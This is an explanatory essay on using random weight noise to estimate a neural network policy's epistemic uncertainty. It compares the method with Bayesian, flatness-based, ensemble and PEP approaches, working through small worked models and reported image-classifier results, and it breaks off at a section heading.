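# Weight Noise as a Measure of What a Neural Network Policy Does Not Know

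## What the method measures and what it is meant to reveal

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. The network is a policy when its input is what an agent observes and its output is what the agent does next. Weight perturbation tests a trained policy by adding small random changes to the weights, feeding in the same observation again, and measuring how far the output moves. The hope is that the output will hardly move where the training data determined the policy's behaviour, and will move a lot where the data left it open. If so, the movement measures the policy's ignorance about that observation, and measuring it takes little computation, no second network and no further training.

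A robot experiment shows why such a measure would be useful. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The training data were 50 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a green cup in a box. They then gave it a black cup. Their test set contains 30 successful and 20 failed runs with the black cup. The policy produced movements in every run, but it attaches no probability to them that might warn an observer. The observer would need another way to tell, from the network alone, when the policy has no good basis for what it is doing.

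### Two kinds of uncertainty

There are two reasons to be unsure what the right output is. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task itself, and more data would not remove it. Sensor noise is the typical example in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023). Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Suppose the people who gave the demonstrations sometimes gripped the cup by the rim and sometimes around the middle. That variety causes aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain after a thousand demonstrations. If the training data contains no black cups, the resulting uncertainty is epistemic, and a few demonstrations with black cups would greatly reduce it.

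Putting numbers on the two requires a way to talk about all the weight settings that the data leave open. The posterior does this. One starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, and updates it on the training data D by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The posterior assigns little probability to weight settings that fit the data badly. If many settings fit about equally well, the posterior is wide. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, since that would mean integrating over all possible settings of the weights.

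With w drawn from the posterior, the variance of an output y for an input x splits into two parts:

Var(y | x, D) = E_w[ Var(y | x, w) ] + Var_w[ E(y | x, w) ]

The total variance of the output is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the variance of the output under a fixed weight setting, averaged over all plausible settings. The epistemic part is the variance of the mean output across those settings.

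Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, tested an entropy version of this split on a toy problem. They trained a small network on 750 points clustered around −4, 0 and 4, with output noise that varied with the input. The epistemic estimate was high where the points were sparse and low where they were dense, as it should be. They added that the results may be less clear on harder problems.

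In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts for twelve methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The equation for the split is exact, but an estimate of the epistemic term can still include much of the aleatoric uncertainty.

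Weight noise also cannot measure every kind of epistemic uncertainty. Nemani and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about its form, such as its architecture or inputs, and weight noise misses the second kind. In their example, a model that used only one of the two variables that mattered stayed highly uncertain until they gave it the other. Adding noise to the weights of the one-variable model would only produce other one-variable models.

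### From weight noise to output variance

Take a network with one output f(x; w) and a small random change δ to its weights, with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Let J be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the input x, written as a row with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the output moves when that weight moves. For small changes,

f(x; w + δ) ≈ f(x; w) + Jδ

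The first term on the right is a constant, so all the variance comes from the second, and

Var[ f(x; w + δ) ] ≈ E[ (Jδ)² ] = J Σ Jᵀ

This is the delta method, an old statistical tool. The 2019 paper *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* calls its two ingredients parameter sensitivity (J) and parameter uncertainty (Σ). J is determined by the trained network and the input, while the person running the test chooses Σ. One can evaluate the formula directly, or draw a handful of random changes to the weights, run the network with each, and take the variance of the outputs. The two approaches agree when the noise is small.

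If Σ is the posterior covariance, J Σ Jᵀ approximates the epistemic part of the decomposition, which is what the test is meant to measure. With any other Σ, the test measures the network's response to that particular noise, which may be unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

Equal noise on every weight can rank inputs by uncertainty in the wrong order, even in a model with only two weights. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then J is just (x₁, x₂) and the formula is exact. Nemani and colleagues work out the epistemic variance of this model. When the posterior treats the weights as uncorrelated, the variance is s₁²x₁² + s₂²x₂², where s₁ and s₂ are the posterior standard deviations of the weights. If the training data varied a lot in x₁ and hardly at all in x₂, s₁ might be 0.1 and s₂ might be 1. The epistemic variance is then 0.09 at the input (3, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). With equal noise of strength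 0.1 on both weights in place of the posterior, the same inputs score 0.09 and 0.01, so the input that the data covered well gets the higher uncertainty score.

*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) lists three principled choices for Σ. One is the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the data constrain each direction in weight space. Another is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The third combines the two. Each is divided by N, the number of training examples, so doubling the data halves the variance, other things equal. For plain random noise of a fixed strength σ, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix. The formula then reduces to σ² times the squared length of J, so the training data can influence the result only through J.

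The principled choices also have problems. Σ has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, and in practice people keep only the diagonal or simplify Σ in some other way. The textbook proof that J Σ Jᵀ approaches the true epistemic variance also requires conditions that, as Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge, neural networks typically do not meet. They offer a second justification with weaker assumptions, which is that with the combined choice of Σ, J Σ Jᵀ approximates how much the output would vary if one retrained the network with single training examples left out.

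### Flatness and output sensitivity

Flatness is how slowly the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It has a large literature because many researchers believe that flat solutions generalise better to new data. Measuring flatness also involves perturbing the weights, so it is easy to confuse with output sensitivity, which is how much the output for a given input changes.

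The two are related, and the relation is simple enough to write down. Let the training loss be half the mean squared error, and add equal noise of strength σ to every weight. To first order,

expected rise in training loss ≈ ½ · average over training inputs of σ²‖J(xᵢ)‖²

output variance at one input x ≈ σ²‖J(x)‖²

Flatness therefore measures output sensitivity averaged over the training set. Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, finds the same link using the Hessian, for networks that fit their data closely. The black cup was not in the training set, so the average does not include it. However flat a network is, its J can still be very large at an input outside the training data.

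Average sensitivity on the training inputs appears to approximate average sensitivity on new inputs from the same distribution. Arpit compared the two across 324 synthetic set-ups with 1,000 training examples each, and they nearly matched over more than five orders of magnitude. The match failed with only 10 training examples, but it did not depend on how much worse the network did on the test inputs, which makes it hard to read sensitivity as a sign of error. A network that has memorised its training set is right on those inputs and often wrong on new ones, yet its average sensitivity is about the same on both. Single inputs may still differ in useful ways, since the result concerns only averages. Arpit leaves inputs from other distributions to future work.

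Flatness can even be a sign of uncertainty about the weights. Where the loss is flat along some direction in weight space, the data do little to determine the weights' position along it, so the inverse Hessian is large there and the posterior is wide. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that flatness is worth having when the flat region contains different high-performing models. Such models agree well enough on the training data but may disagree on an unfamiliar input.

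Flatness and equal-noise sensitivity also both depend on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect the predictions. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by some number α and dividing those of the next by α leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the flatness by any amount, as *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) recounts. For example, in the network w₂w₁x at x = 1, the squared length of J is 2 when both weights are 1. When w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, the function is the same, but the squared length of J is about 100. A Σ that rescales with the weights, as the inverse Fisher information does where it exists, cancels this effect. Equal noise does not, so the raw size of the movement means little unless it is compared with the movement at other inputs of the same network.

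The evidence on whether flat solutions generalise better is mixed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments in which flatter solutions generalised worse, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes judging sharpness by the complexity of the function the network has learned, without a general preference for flatness. Even a settled answer would only rank whole networks, which would not help anyone decide whether to trust a network about a particular cup.

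### Other ways to get a spread of predictions

Weight perturbation has several better-known alternatives. One is the deep ensemble, a set of networks trained independently from different random starts, whose disagreement about an input serves as the estimate of uncertainty. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to make each prediction.

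Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times on the same input, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and uses the spread of the outputs as its estimate of uncertainty. This adds no computation to training, but Lee and Har point out that it is of limited use for large pretrained models that were trained without dropout.

Bayesian approximations estimate the posterior over the weights, then average over many plausible weight settings instead of picking one as ordinary training does. The Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with its spread set by the curvature of the loss. SWAG fits a Gaussian to copies of the weights saved during training.

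Seen this way, adding equal random noise to the weights is a very rough Bayesian approximation: a Gaussian around the trained weights with a hand-picked spread. Ensembles are less closely related to weight noise, because independently trained networks can lie too far apart in weight space for small noise around one to reach another. Arpit therefore distinguishes the local variance around one trained network from the global variance that comes from retraining. The two are equal in linear regression with noisy labels, but not in general.

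### Three targets and two yardsticks

The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the black-cup test, the 20 failures are the positive cases and the 30 successes are the negative ones, which gives 600 failure-success pairs. An AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the failed run had the higher score in 540 of them.

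AUROC depends only on the ranking, so multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so about 90 per cent of predictions made with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. A score can rank well and still be badly calibrated. The variance from weight noise starts out this way, because its size depends on a σ that the experimenter chose.

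Researchers have used scores like these for three purposes, and what counts as a positive case depends on the purpose. The first is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the training data did not cover. The second is to predict errors, and the third is to measure epistemic uncertainty as the decomposition defines it. Success at one is not evidence of success at the others. For example, the black cup was unfamiliar in all 50 runs, but 30 of them succeeded. An alarm that went off at every unfamiliar cup would have detected the unfamiliar object in all 50 runs without helping to predict which ones would fail.

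The same thing happens on a larger scale. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the best detector of corrupted images was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. But it could not separate the network's correct answers from its wrong ones on ordinary images. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports a similar result in medical imaging, where feature-based methods were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs and confidence-based methods were better at detecting failures.

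Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the gap between what these methods measure and what they are meant to reveal is fundamental. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence if the aeroplane has the features it uses to tell them apart, and a familiar image can be ambiguous. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. They find that ensembles and Bayesian methods do not solve the problem either.

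Weight noise has the same problem, at least in the last layer. The gradient of an output with respect to the last layer's weights consists of the features that feed into that layer, so if a dog and a cat produce the same features, noise on those weights will give them the same score whatever Σ is.

Epistemic uncertainty is the hardest of the three to test for. An experimenter knows which inputs were unfamiliar and which answers were wrong, but Schmitt and colleagues note that many practical applications offer no true value of epistemic variance to compare an estimate with. Like most of the field, they use prediction error instead, which mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. A high AUROC for failures is therefore indirect evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. Direct evidence requires a model small enough that its posterior can be computed exactly.

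## Two small models in which the right answer can be calculated

Linear regression with two weights is small enough that the right answer can be calculated. The output is f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and each training label is the true output plus noise of variance 1. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and precision 1, where precision is one divided by the variance. Of the 101 training points, 100 are at the input (1, 0) and one is at (0, 1). The output is w₁ at (1, 0) and w₂ at (0, 1), so the data give 100 noisy measurements of w₁ and one of w₂.

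### The exact answer against equal noise

When the output is linear in the weights and both the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the posterior is Gaussian too. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, proves this and gives the covariance. With noise of variance 1, each training point x adds the matrix xxᵀ to the precision:

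posterior precision = I + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ = diag(1 + 100, 1 + 1) = diag(101, 2)

The posterior variances are therefore 1/101 for w₁ and 1/2 for w₂, and the epistemic variance at an input x is x₁²/101 + x₂²/2. Equal noise of strength σ on both weights gives an output variance of σ²(x₁² + x₂²). Both formulas are exact because the model is linear. The table compares them at three inputs, first with the original data and then with a hundred times as much data in the same proportions.

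| Input | Bayes, 101 points | Bayes, 10,100 points | Equal noise, any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | σ² |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.0099 | σ² |
| (10, 0) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100σ² |

No value of σ makes the whole last column correct. If σ² is 0.0099, equal noise gives the right variance at (1, 0) and (10, 0) but one fifty times too small at (0, 1). If σ² is 0.5, equal noise is right at (0, 1) but gives a variance of 50 at (10, 0), where the right answer is 0.99. Equal noise also ranks the inputs wrongly, because it gives the same variance to an input that occurs a hundred times in the training set and one that occurs once. It would therefore pick out the rarer input with an AUROC of 0.5.

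Equal noise does get the comparison between (1, 0) and (10, 0) right. The variance at (10, 0) should be a hundred times as large, because an error in w₁ has ten times the effect when x₁ is ten times as large. An experimenter whose unfamiliar inputs were larger versions of the familiar ones would conclude that the method works, even though the score contains no information about the training data.

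The bigger problem is that the score doesn't shrink when data are added. With 10,100 points, the Bayesian variance at (0, 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.0099, while equal noise still gives σ². It would give σ² even with no training data, because J here is just the input. Training a neural network does change J, but nothing in the formula σ²‖J‖² makes the score fall as examples accumulate. Making σ smaller by hand for larger training sets would correct the overall level, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still have equal scores.

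### Flat directions and flat minima

The Bayesian standard deviations follow from the curvature of the loss. The loss here is half the summed squared error plus half the squared length of w, which equals the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. Its second derivative is 101 along w₁ and 2 along w₂. Moving 0.1 from the minimum along w₁ raises the loss by about a half, as does moving 0.71 along w₂. These distances are the posterior standard deviations, and the larger one is along w₂, the flatter direction, which the data determine poorly.

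This seems to clash with the claim that flat minima generalise better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argue that a network at a flat minimum can be described in fewer bits than one at a sharp minimum, because many of its weights can be rounded with little effect on the error. By the minimum description length principle, a network with a shorter description is simpler and should overfit less. In the Bayesian version of this argument, a flat minimum is a wide peak of the posterior that holds a lot of probability.

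They built a training algorithm on this idea and tested it on a task with 200 noisy examples, where the network had to classify points by whether their first coordinate was above zero. The noise made 9.27 per cent the minimum error for any method. Ten conventionally trained networks averaged 1.22 percentage points above that minimum, while ten that started from the same weights but used the flat-minimum algorithm averaged 0.08 points above it. The algorithm had effectively removed all but one hidden unit, along with the irrelevant second coordinate.

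The two claims about flatness can both be true because they are about different comparisons. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compare whole networks by their average error on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs. The claim about the posterior is a comparison between directions in the weight space of one model, where uncertainty about a direction matters only at inputs whose output depends on it. In the regression, the epistemic variance is 0.5 at (0, 1) but averages only 0.015 over new inputs drawn in the same 100-to-1 proportions, because only one input in 101 depends on w₂.

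The definition requires weights that can change without much effect on the outputs over some set of inputs. In practice, their algorithm uses the training inputs as that set, which matters for unfamiliar inputs. If no training point lay at (0, 1), w₂ would have no effect on the training outputs and could be left out of the description. Predictions at (1, 0) would be just as good as before, but at (0, 1) the data would provide no information, and the variance would be the prior's variance of 1.

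A fair amount of evidence supports the claim about generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* recounts the influential 2017 finding by Keskar and colleagues that training on small random batches of data leads to flatter minima than training on large ones. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a larger comparison from 2019, in which Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures of network complexity and found that sharpness measures predicted generalisation best. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the association as consistent across experiments, but it also treats one objection from 2017 as a critical limitation. That objection applies equally to weight noise and flatness.

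### The rescaling objection

The objection is that rescaling the weights can change flatness without changing the predictions. It comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, and a network with four weights shows that rescaling can also distort comparisons between inputs:

f(x) = v₁·relu(w₁x) + v₂·relu(−w₂x)

The rectifier relu(z) returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. With all four weights equal to 1, the network computes the absolute value of x. The unit with weights w₁ and v₁ handles positive inputs, and the other handles negative ones.

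Now set w₁ to 10 and v₁ to 0.1. As with the network w₂w₁x earlier, the function stays the same and the gradient at x = 1 grows, but the gradient at x = −1 does not:

at x = 1: ‖J‖² = w₁² + v₁² = 2 before, 100.01 after

at x = −1: ‖J‖² = w₂² + v₂² = 2 before, 2 after

Two inputs that had equal scores under equal noise now have scores that differ by a factor of 50, although the network's predictions are unchanged. Rescaling the other unit instead would reverse which input has the higher score. Comparing inputs within one network removes a change of scale that affects every input equally, but this change affects only the positive inputs.

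Dinh and colleagues proved general versions of this for rectifier networks. For any minimum at which the loss has some curvature, another weight setting computes exactly the same function, and its largest curvature can be as high as one likes. The definition in terms of volume fails because every minimum has infinite volume. The proof starts with a small box of good weight settings around the minimum. If the two layers have equally many weights, rescaling the box leaves its volume unchanged, and a large enough factor moves it clear of the original. All the networks in the new box are still good, so repeating the step adds the same volume each time, without limit.

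*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* acknowledges that such counterexamples exist but argues that sharpness and test error correlate strongly at the minima that training reaches in practice. This is a reasonable defence of a correlation between networks trained in similar ways, but it is less useful for perturbing weights, because even a mild imbalance distorts the comparison between inputs. With w₁ = 2 and v₁ = 0.5, the squared gradient at x = 1 is 4.25, more than twice its value at x = −1.

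Dinh and colleagues also object that a minimum can look flatter or sharper when the weights are written in different coordinates, for example when a weight vector is stored as a length and a direction. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace this to a hidden assumption about the metric, which is the way of measuring distance between weight settings. Curvature is always relative to a metric, but people usually assume ordinary distance and then forget to convert it when they change coordinates. If one multiplies the Hessian by the inverse of the metric and converts both properly, the product's determinant, trace and eigenvalues are the same in all coordinates.

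The equivalent for weight noise is to convert the noise along with the weights. This guarantees consistency, but it works for any metric, so it does not determine which noise to start with. Kristiadi and colleagues also leave symmetries within one set of coordinates, such as the rescaling of w₁ and v₁, to future work.

Several researchers have designed measures of flatness that rescaling cannot change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the weights. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, later work with invariant measures reaffirmed the link between flatness and generalisation, so the rescaling objection applies to particular measures of flatness and does not refute the link.

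The same approach works for weight noise if the noise on each weight is proportional to that weight's size. In the four-weight network, w₁ and v₁ then each contribute (σw₁v₁)² to the output variance at x = 1, so the total is 2σ² whether w₁ is 1 or 10. This answers the rescaling objection, but the variance is also 2σ² at x = −1, however many training points lie on either side, so it still does not depend on the amount of data.

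### Why noise shaped by the data escapes

Noise shaped by the curvature of the training loss solves both problems, at least to first order. Suppose that 100 training points lie at x = 1 and one at x = −1, that the labels average 1 at each place, and that the label noise again has variance 1. Let the prior be flat, so that all the curvature comes from the data. To first order, the output at x = 1 changes only when the weights move along J. Each training point there contributes ‖J‖² to the curvature in that direction, for a total of 100‖J‖². The variance of the noise is the inverse of the curvature, and the output variance is ‖J‖² times that:

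all weights 1: 2 / (100 × 2) = 0.01

w₁ = 10, v₁ = 0.1: 100.01 / (100 × 100.01) = 0.01

Rescaling makes the output more sensitive and the loss more curved by the same factor, so the noise shrinks just enough to cancel the change. At x = −1, which has one training point, the variance is 2 / (1 × 2) = 1. These variances are correct because the average of a hundred measurements with noise of variance 1 has variance 0.01, and a single measurement has variance 1.

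The general argument takes one line. If a matrix A rescales the weights, the gradient becomes JA⁻¹ and the curvature matrix H becomes A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹. The output variance is then

(JA⁻¹)(AH⁻¹Aᵀ)(A⁻ᵀJᵀ) = JH⁻¹Jᵀ

which is what it was before.

The cancellation fails when the prior isn't flat. Adding a prior precision of 1 to the curvature gives a variance of 2/3 at x = −1 when w₂ and v₂ are both 1, but 0.99 when w₂ = 10 and v₂ = 0.1. At x = 1 the effect is tiny, because a hundred data points outweigh the prior. So the variance depends on the arbitrary scaling of w₂ and v₂ mainly where data are scarce, which is where its accuracy matters most.

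Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, show that the Laplace approximation has the same flaw in networks of any size. It gives different covariances to different weight settings that compute the same function. Leaving out the prior does not work for the usual Laplace approximation of a large network, because the curvature matrix then has no inverse.

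### Why a real network's basin is not a bowl

Even the four-weight network's curvature matrix has no inverse. When all the weights are 1, its eigenvalues are 200, 2, 0 and 0. The zeros correspond to directions that raise one weight of a unit and lower the other by the same amount, because the output depends only on the products w₁v₁ and w₂v₂.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have spent some twenty years developing singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models of this kind. Daniel Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, explains the basics in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Classical statistics assumes that different weights give different functions and that every small change to the weights changes the function. Under those conditions, the posterior settles into a Gaussian around the best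 weights as data accumulate, and the loss near those weights is bowl-shaped. The two-weight regression meets both conditions, but neural networks don't.

Rescaling is only part of the reason. Roy and colleagues use the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, the usual approximation to the Hessian. This matrix is a sum with one term for each output on each training example, so a network with a million weights and one output, trained on 1,000 examples, has at least 999,000 independent directions with zero curvature. Moving along some of these directions changes no prediction at any input, as with rescaling. Moving along others keeps the training predictions the same but changes predictions elsewhere, as changing w₂ would in the regression if no training point lay at (0, 1).

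Weight directions that change predictions only away from the training data are very close to what a measure of ignorance should detect. Roy and colleagues prove that if one samples only weight settings that agree with the trained network on every training input, the output variance is zero on the training data. At a new input, the variance is positive if some smooth path through those settings leads to a different prediction. But the size of that variance depends on how far along the path the samples go, which the data can't determine. In the Laplace approximation, all the spread in the zero-curvature directions comes from the prior.

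Approximating the loss as quadratic causes a further error, because the set of weights that minimize it is curved. If all weights start at 1 and w₁ rises to 1.5 while v₁ falls to 0.5, the quadratic approximation predicts no change in the loss, because the curvature in that direction is zero. In fact the output at x = 1 drops from 1 to 0.75, two and a half standard deviations from the value that the hundred training points support. To keep the loss at its minimum, the weights have to follow the curve w₁v₁ = 1, but a Gaussian spreads along a straight line.

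The same failure is much more severe in large networks. Roy and colleagues sampled weights from a Laplace approximation for a network that classifies handwritten digits, and accuracy was 15 per cent. When they used the same weight distribution with a linearised network, for which the valley is straight, accuracy was 93 per cent.

At some weight settings the valley isn't a smooth curve. If we remove the rectifier, so that a unit computes v₁w₁x, and the hundred labels at x = 1 average zero, the best settings form two lines, w₁ = 0 and v₁ = 0, which cross at the origin. Changing either weight alone from the origin leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both by t raises it by 50t⁴. Every second derivative of the loss is zero there, so a quadratic approximation misses the rise. The gradient J is also zero there, so the first-order sensitivity score would be zero at every input.

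Singular learning theory replaces curvature at such points with a measure of degeneracy called the local learning coefficient. In the simplest cases, the loss is a sum of squares and the coefficient is half the number of squares. With ten weights, a loss with ten squares has a coefficient of 5. A loss with only eight has a coefficient of 4, and the weights can move in two directions without changing it. A Bayesian posterior favours both a low loss and a low coefficient, and the balance between them shifts as data accumulate. The theory therefore predicts that the posterior can jump from one region of weight space to another, whereas in the classical theory it shrinks smoothly around one point.

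Murfet and his colleagues found distinct stages in the training of language models with about three million weights, but he says that nobody knows whether the prediction matters for very large models. The step from Bayesian updating to ordinary training also has no rigorous justification yet. Like flatness, the coefficient describes a whole solution, so it cannot show whether a particular input is unfamiliar.

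## Equal random noise on the weights of image networks

Equal noise can improve the predictions of a large image classifier, although it ranks inputs wrongly even in a model with two weights. Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues (2020) tested the plainest form of the method in *PEP* (Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation), which averages the predictions of several noisy copies of one trained network. They call it perhaps the simplest possible Laplace approximation, since they choose a single number for the spread of the noise by trial and don't calculate any curvature.

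### How PEP works

The method has three steps:

1. Make several copies of the trained network and add independent Gaussian noise of strength σ to the weights of each copy.
2. Show an image to every copy and average the class probabilities that they give.
3. Repeat this for different values of σ on a validation set, which is a set of labelled images kept out of training, and keep the σ with the highest log-likelihood.

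The log-likelihood is the sum, over the images, of the log probability given to the correct label. A confident mistake lowers it a lot.

As σ grows from zero, a trained network's log-likelihood rises to a clear peak before it falls steeply. For InceptionV3, an image classifier, the peak came at a σ of about 0.0019. Mehrtash and colleagues used 5 copies to find the peak on ImageNet and 10 for the final test.

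σ is chosen on validation data, so it can shrink if more training data reduces overfitting. But as in the two-weight regression, a single σ sets only the overall level of the noise and does not correct the ranking of inputs.

### Where the gain in likelihood comes from

Let pᵢ be the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label of image i. When the noise δ is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the average probability over the noisy copies:

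E[pᵢ(w + δ)] ≈ pᵢ + (σ²/2) Δpᵢ

Here Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight. The first-order term drops out because the noise has mean zero. Taking logarithms, using ln(1 + z) ≈ z and summing over the images gives the gain in log-likelihood:

gain ≈ (σ²/2) Σᵢ Δpᵢ / pᵢ

Differentiating ln pᵢ twice shows that Δpᵢ/pᵢ equals Δ ln pᵢ + ‖∇ ln pᵢ‖². If L is the log-likelihood of the original network, then

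gain ≈ (σ²/2) [ ΔL + Σᵢ ‖∇ ln pᵢ‖² ]

The sum of squared gradients is the trace of the empirical Fisher information, a version of the Fisher information computed from the observed labels. The supplement to *PEP* shows that the third-order term of the expansion is also zero, so the error is of order σ⁴.

This formula includes both flatness and output sensitivity. The term with ΔL is the average change in log-likelihood for a single noisy copy. It is usually negative near the best weights, and it is small when the validation loss is flat. The term with the squared gradients is the benefit of averaging the copies. It is half the variance that the noise causes in ln pᵢ, summed over the images, so it is never negative. PEP therefore helps when the copies disagree a lot but each is still nearly as good as the original.

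The two terms cancel if the network's probabilities are right. Suppose that the label of an image is random and that each class c occurs with exactly the probability p_c that the network predicts. The expected value of Δp/p is then

Σ_c p_c · (Δp_c / p_c) = Δ Σ_c p_c = Δ1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. To this order, such a network would gain nothing from the noise.

An overconfident network can gain a lot from averaging its noisy copies. Suppose a network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, and averaging lowers this to 0.97. The log-likelihood rises by 0.091 per image if the network is right about only 90 per cent of such images, but falls by 0.009 per image if it is right about 99 per cent of them.

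Mehrtash and colleagues conjecture that a positive gain is characteristic of an overfitted network, whose weights suit the training data but are some way from the best weights for new data. They tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They saved each network after every pass through the training data and measured overfitting as the test loss minus the training loss. The gain and the best σ both grew with overfitting. So the best σ mainly reflects how overfitted the network is as a whole, rather than how much it knows about a given image.

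### The ImageNet results

The main experiment used six networks that others had trained on ImageNet. Mehrtash and colleagues added noise only to the weights of the convolutional layers. They used 5,000 images to choose σ and another 45,000 for testing.

The PEP paper compares PEP with temperature scaling, which divides the scores used to compute the class probabilities by a single number T, chosen using the same 5,000 images. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident but doesn't change which class is most probable.

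The table gives the negative log-likelihood per image and the expected calibration error. The calibration error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Lower is better for both.

| Network | Neg. log-likelihood: original | Temperature scaling | PEP | Calibration error (%): original | Temperature scaling | PEP |
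|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.030 | 1.018 | 0.997 | 3.47 | 1.52 | 2.03 |
| DenseNet169 | 1.035 | 1.007 | 0.940 | 5.47 | 1.75 | 2.35 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 1.80 | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| ResNet50 | 1.084 | 1.057 | 1.023 | 5.08 | 1.97 | 2.94 |
| VGG16 | 1.199 | 1.193 | 1.164 | 2.52 | 2.08 | 1.64 |
| VGG19 | 1.176 | 1.171 | 1.165 | 4.77 | 4.50 | 4.48 |

PEP had the best likelihood for all six networks, although the difference was not statistically significant for VGG19. DenseNet169 improved the most. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels rose from 0.355 to 0.391, and its error rate fell from 25.31 to 23.74 per cent.

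The results for calibration error are less consistent. Temperature scaling did better than PEP on both DenseNets and on ResNet50, and PEP slightly increased InceptionV3's calibration error.

The InceptionV3 results also show that PEP does more than reduce overconfidence. The best T for this network was 0.91, so judged by likelihood it was slightly underconfident before PEP. PEP still improved its likelihood and lowered its error rate from 22.96 to 22.26 per cent. Averaging the copies can change which class gets the highest probability, so part of the gain probably comes from combining classifiers that make different mistakes.

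### Dropout and ensembles on smaller networks

Mehrtash and colleagues trained smaller networks themselves in order to compare PEP with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. They trained each network 25 times from different random starts, and each ensemble combined ten networks. These are the results for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Method | MNIST: neg. log-likelihood | MNIST: calibration error (%) | CIFAR-10: neg. log-likelihood | CIFAR-10: calibration error (%) | CIFAR-10: classification error (%) |
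|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.096 | 1.32 | 1.063 | 11.72 | 33.0 |
| PEP | 0.079 | 0.53 | 0.982 | 4.60 | 32.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.42 | 0.956 | 1.32 | 33.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.094 | 2.57 | 0.798 | 7.11 | 27.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.044 | 0.84 | 0.709 | 8.87 | 22.9 |

Deep ensembles had the best likelihood and the fewest errors on these two tasks and three others. PEP had a lower calibration error than the ensembles on CIFAR-10, but its predictions were much less accurate. The comparison with dropout is not quite fair to PEP, because the dropout networks were trained separately with dropout, which itself tends to reduce overfitting.

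Unlike on ImageNet, temperature scaling had a better likelihood than PEP on all five tasks, even though temperature scaling adjusts only one number and does not change the weights.

### Good calibration on average says little about single images

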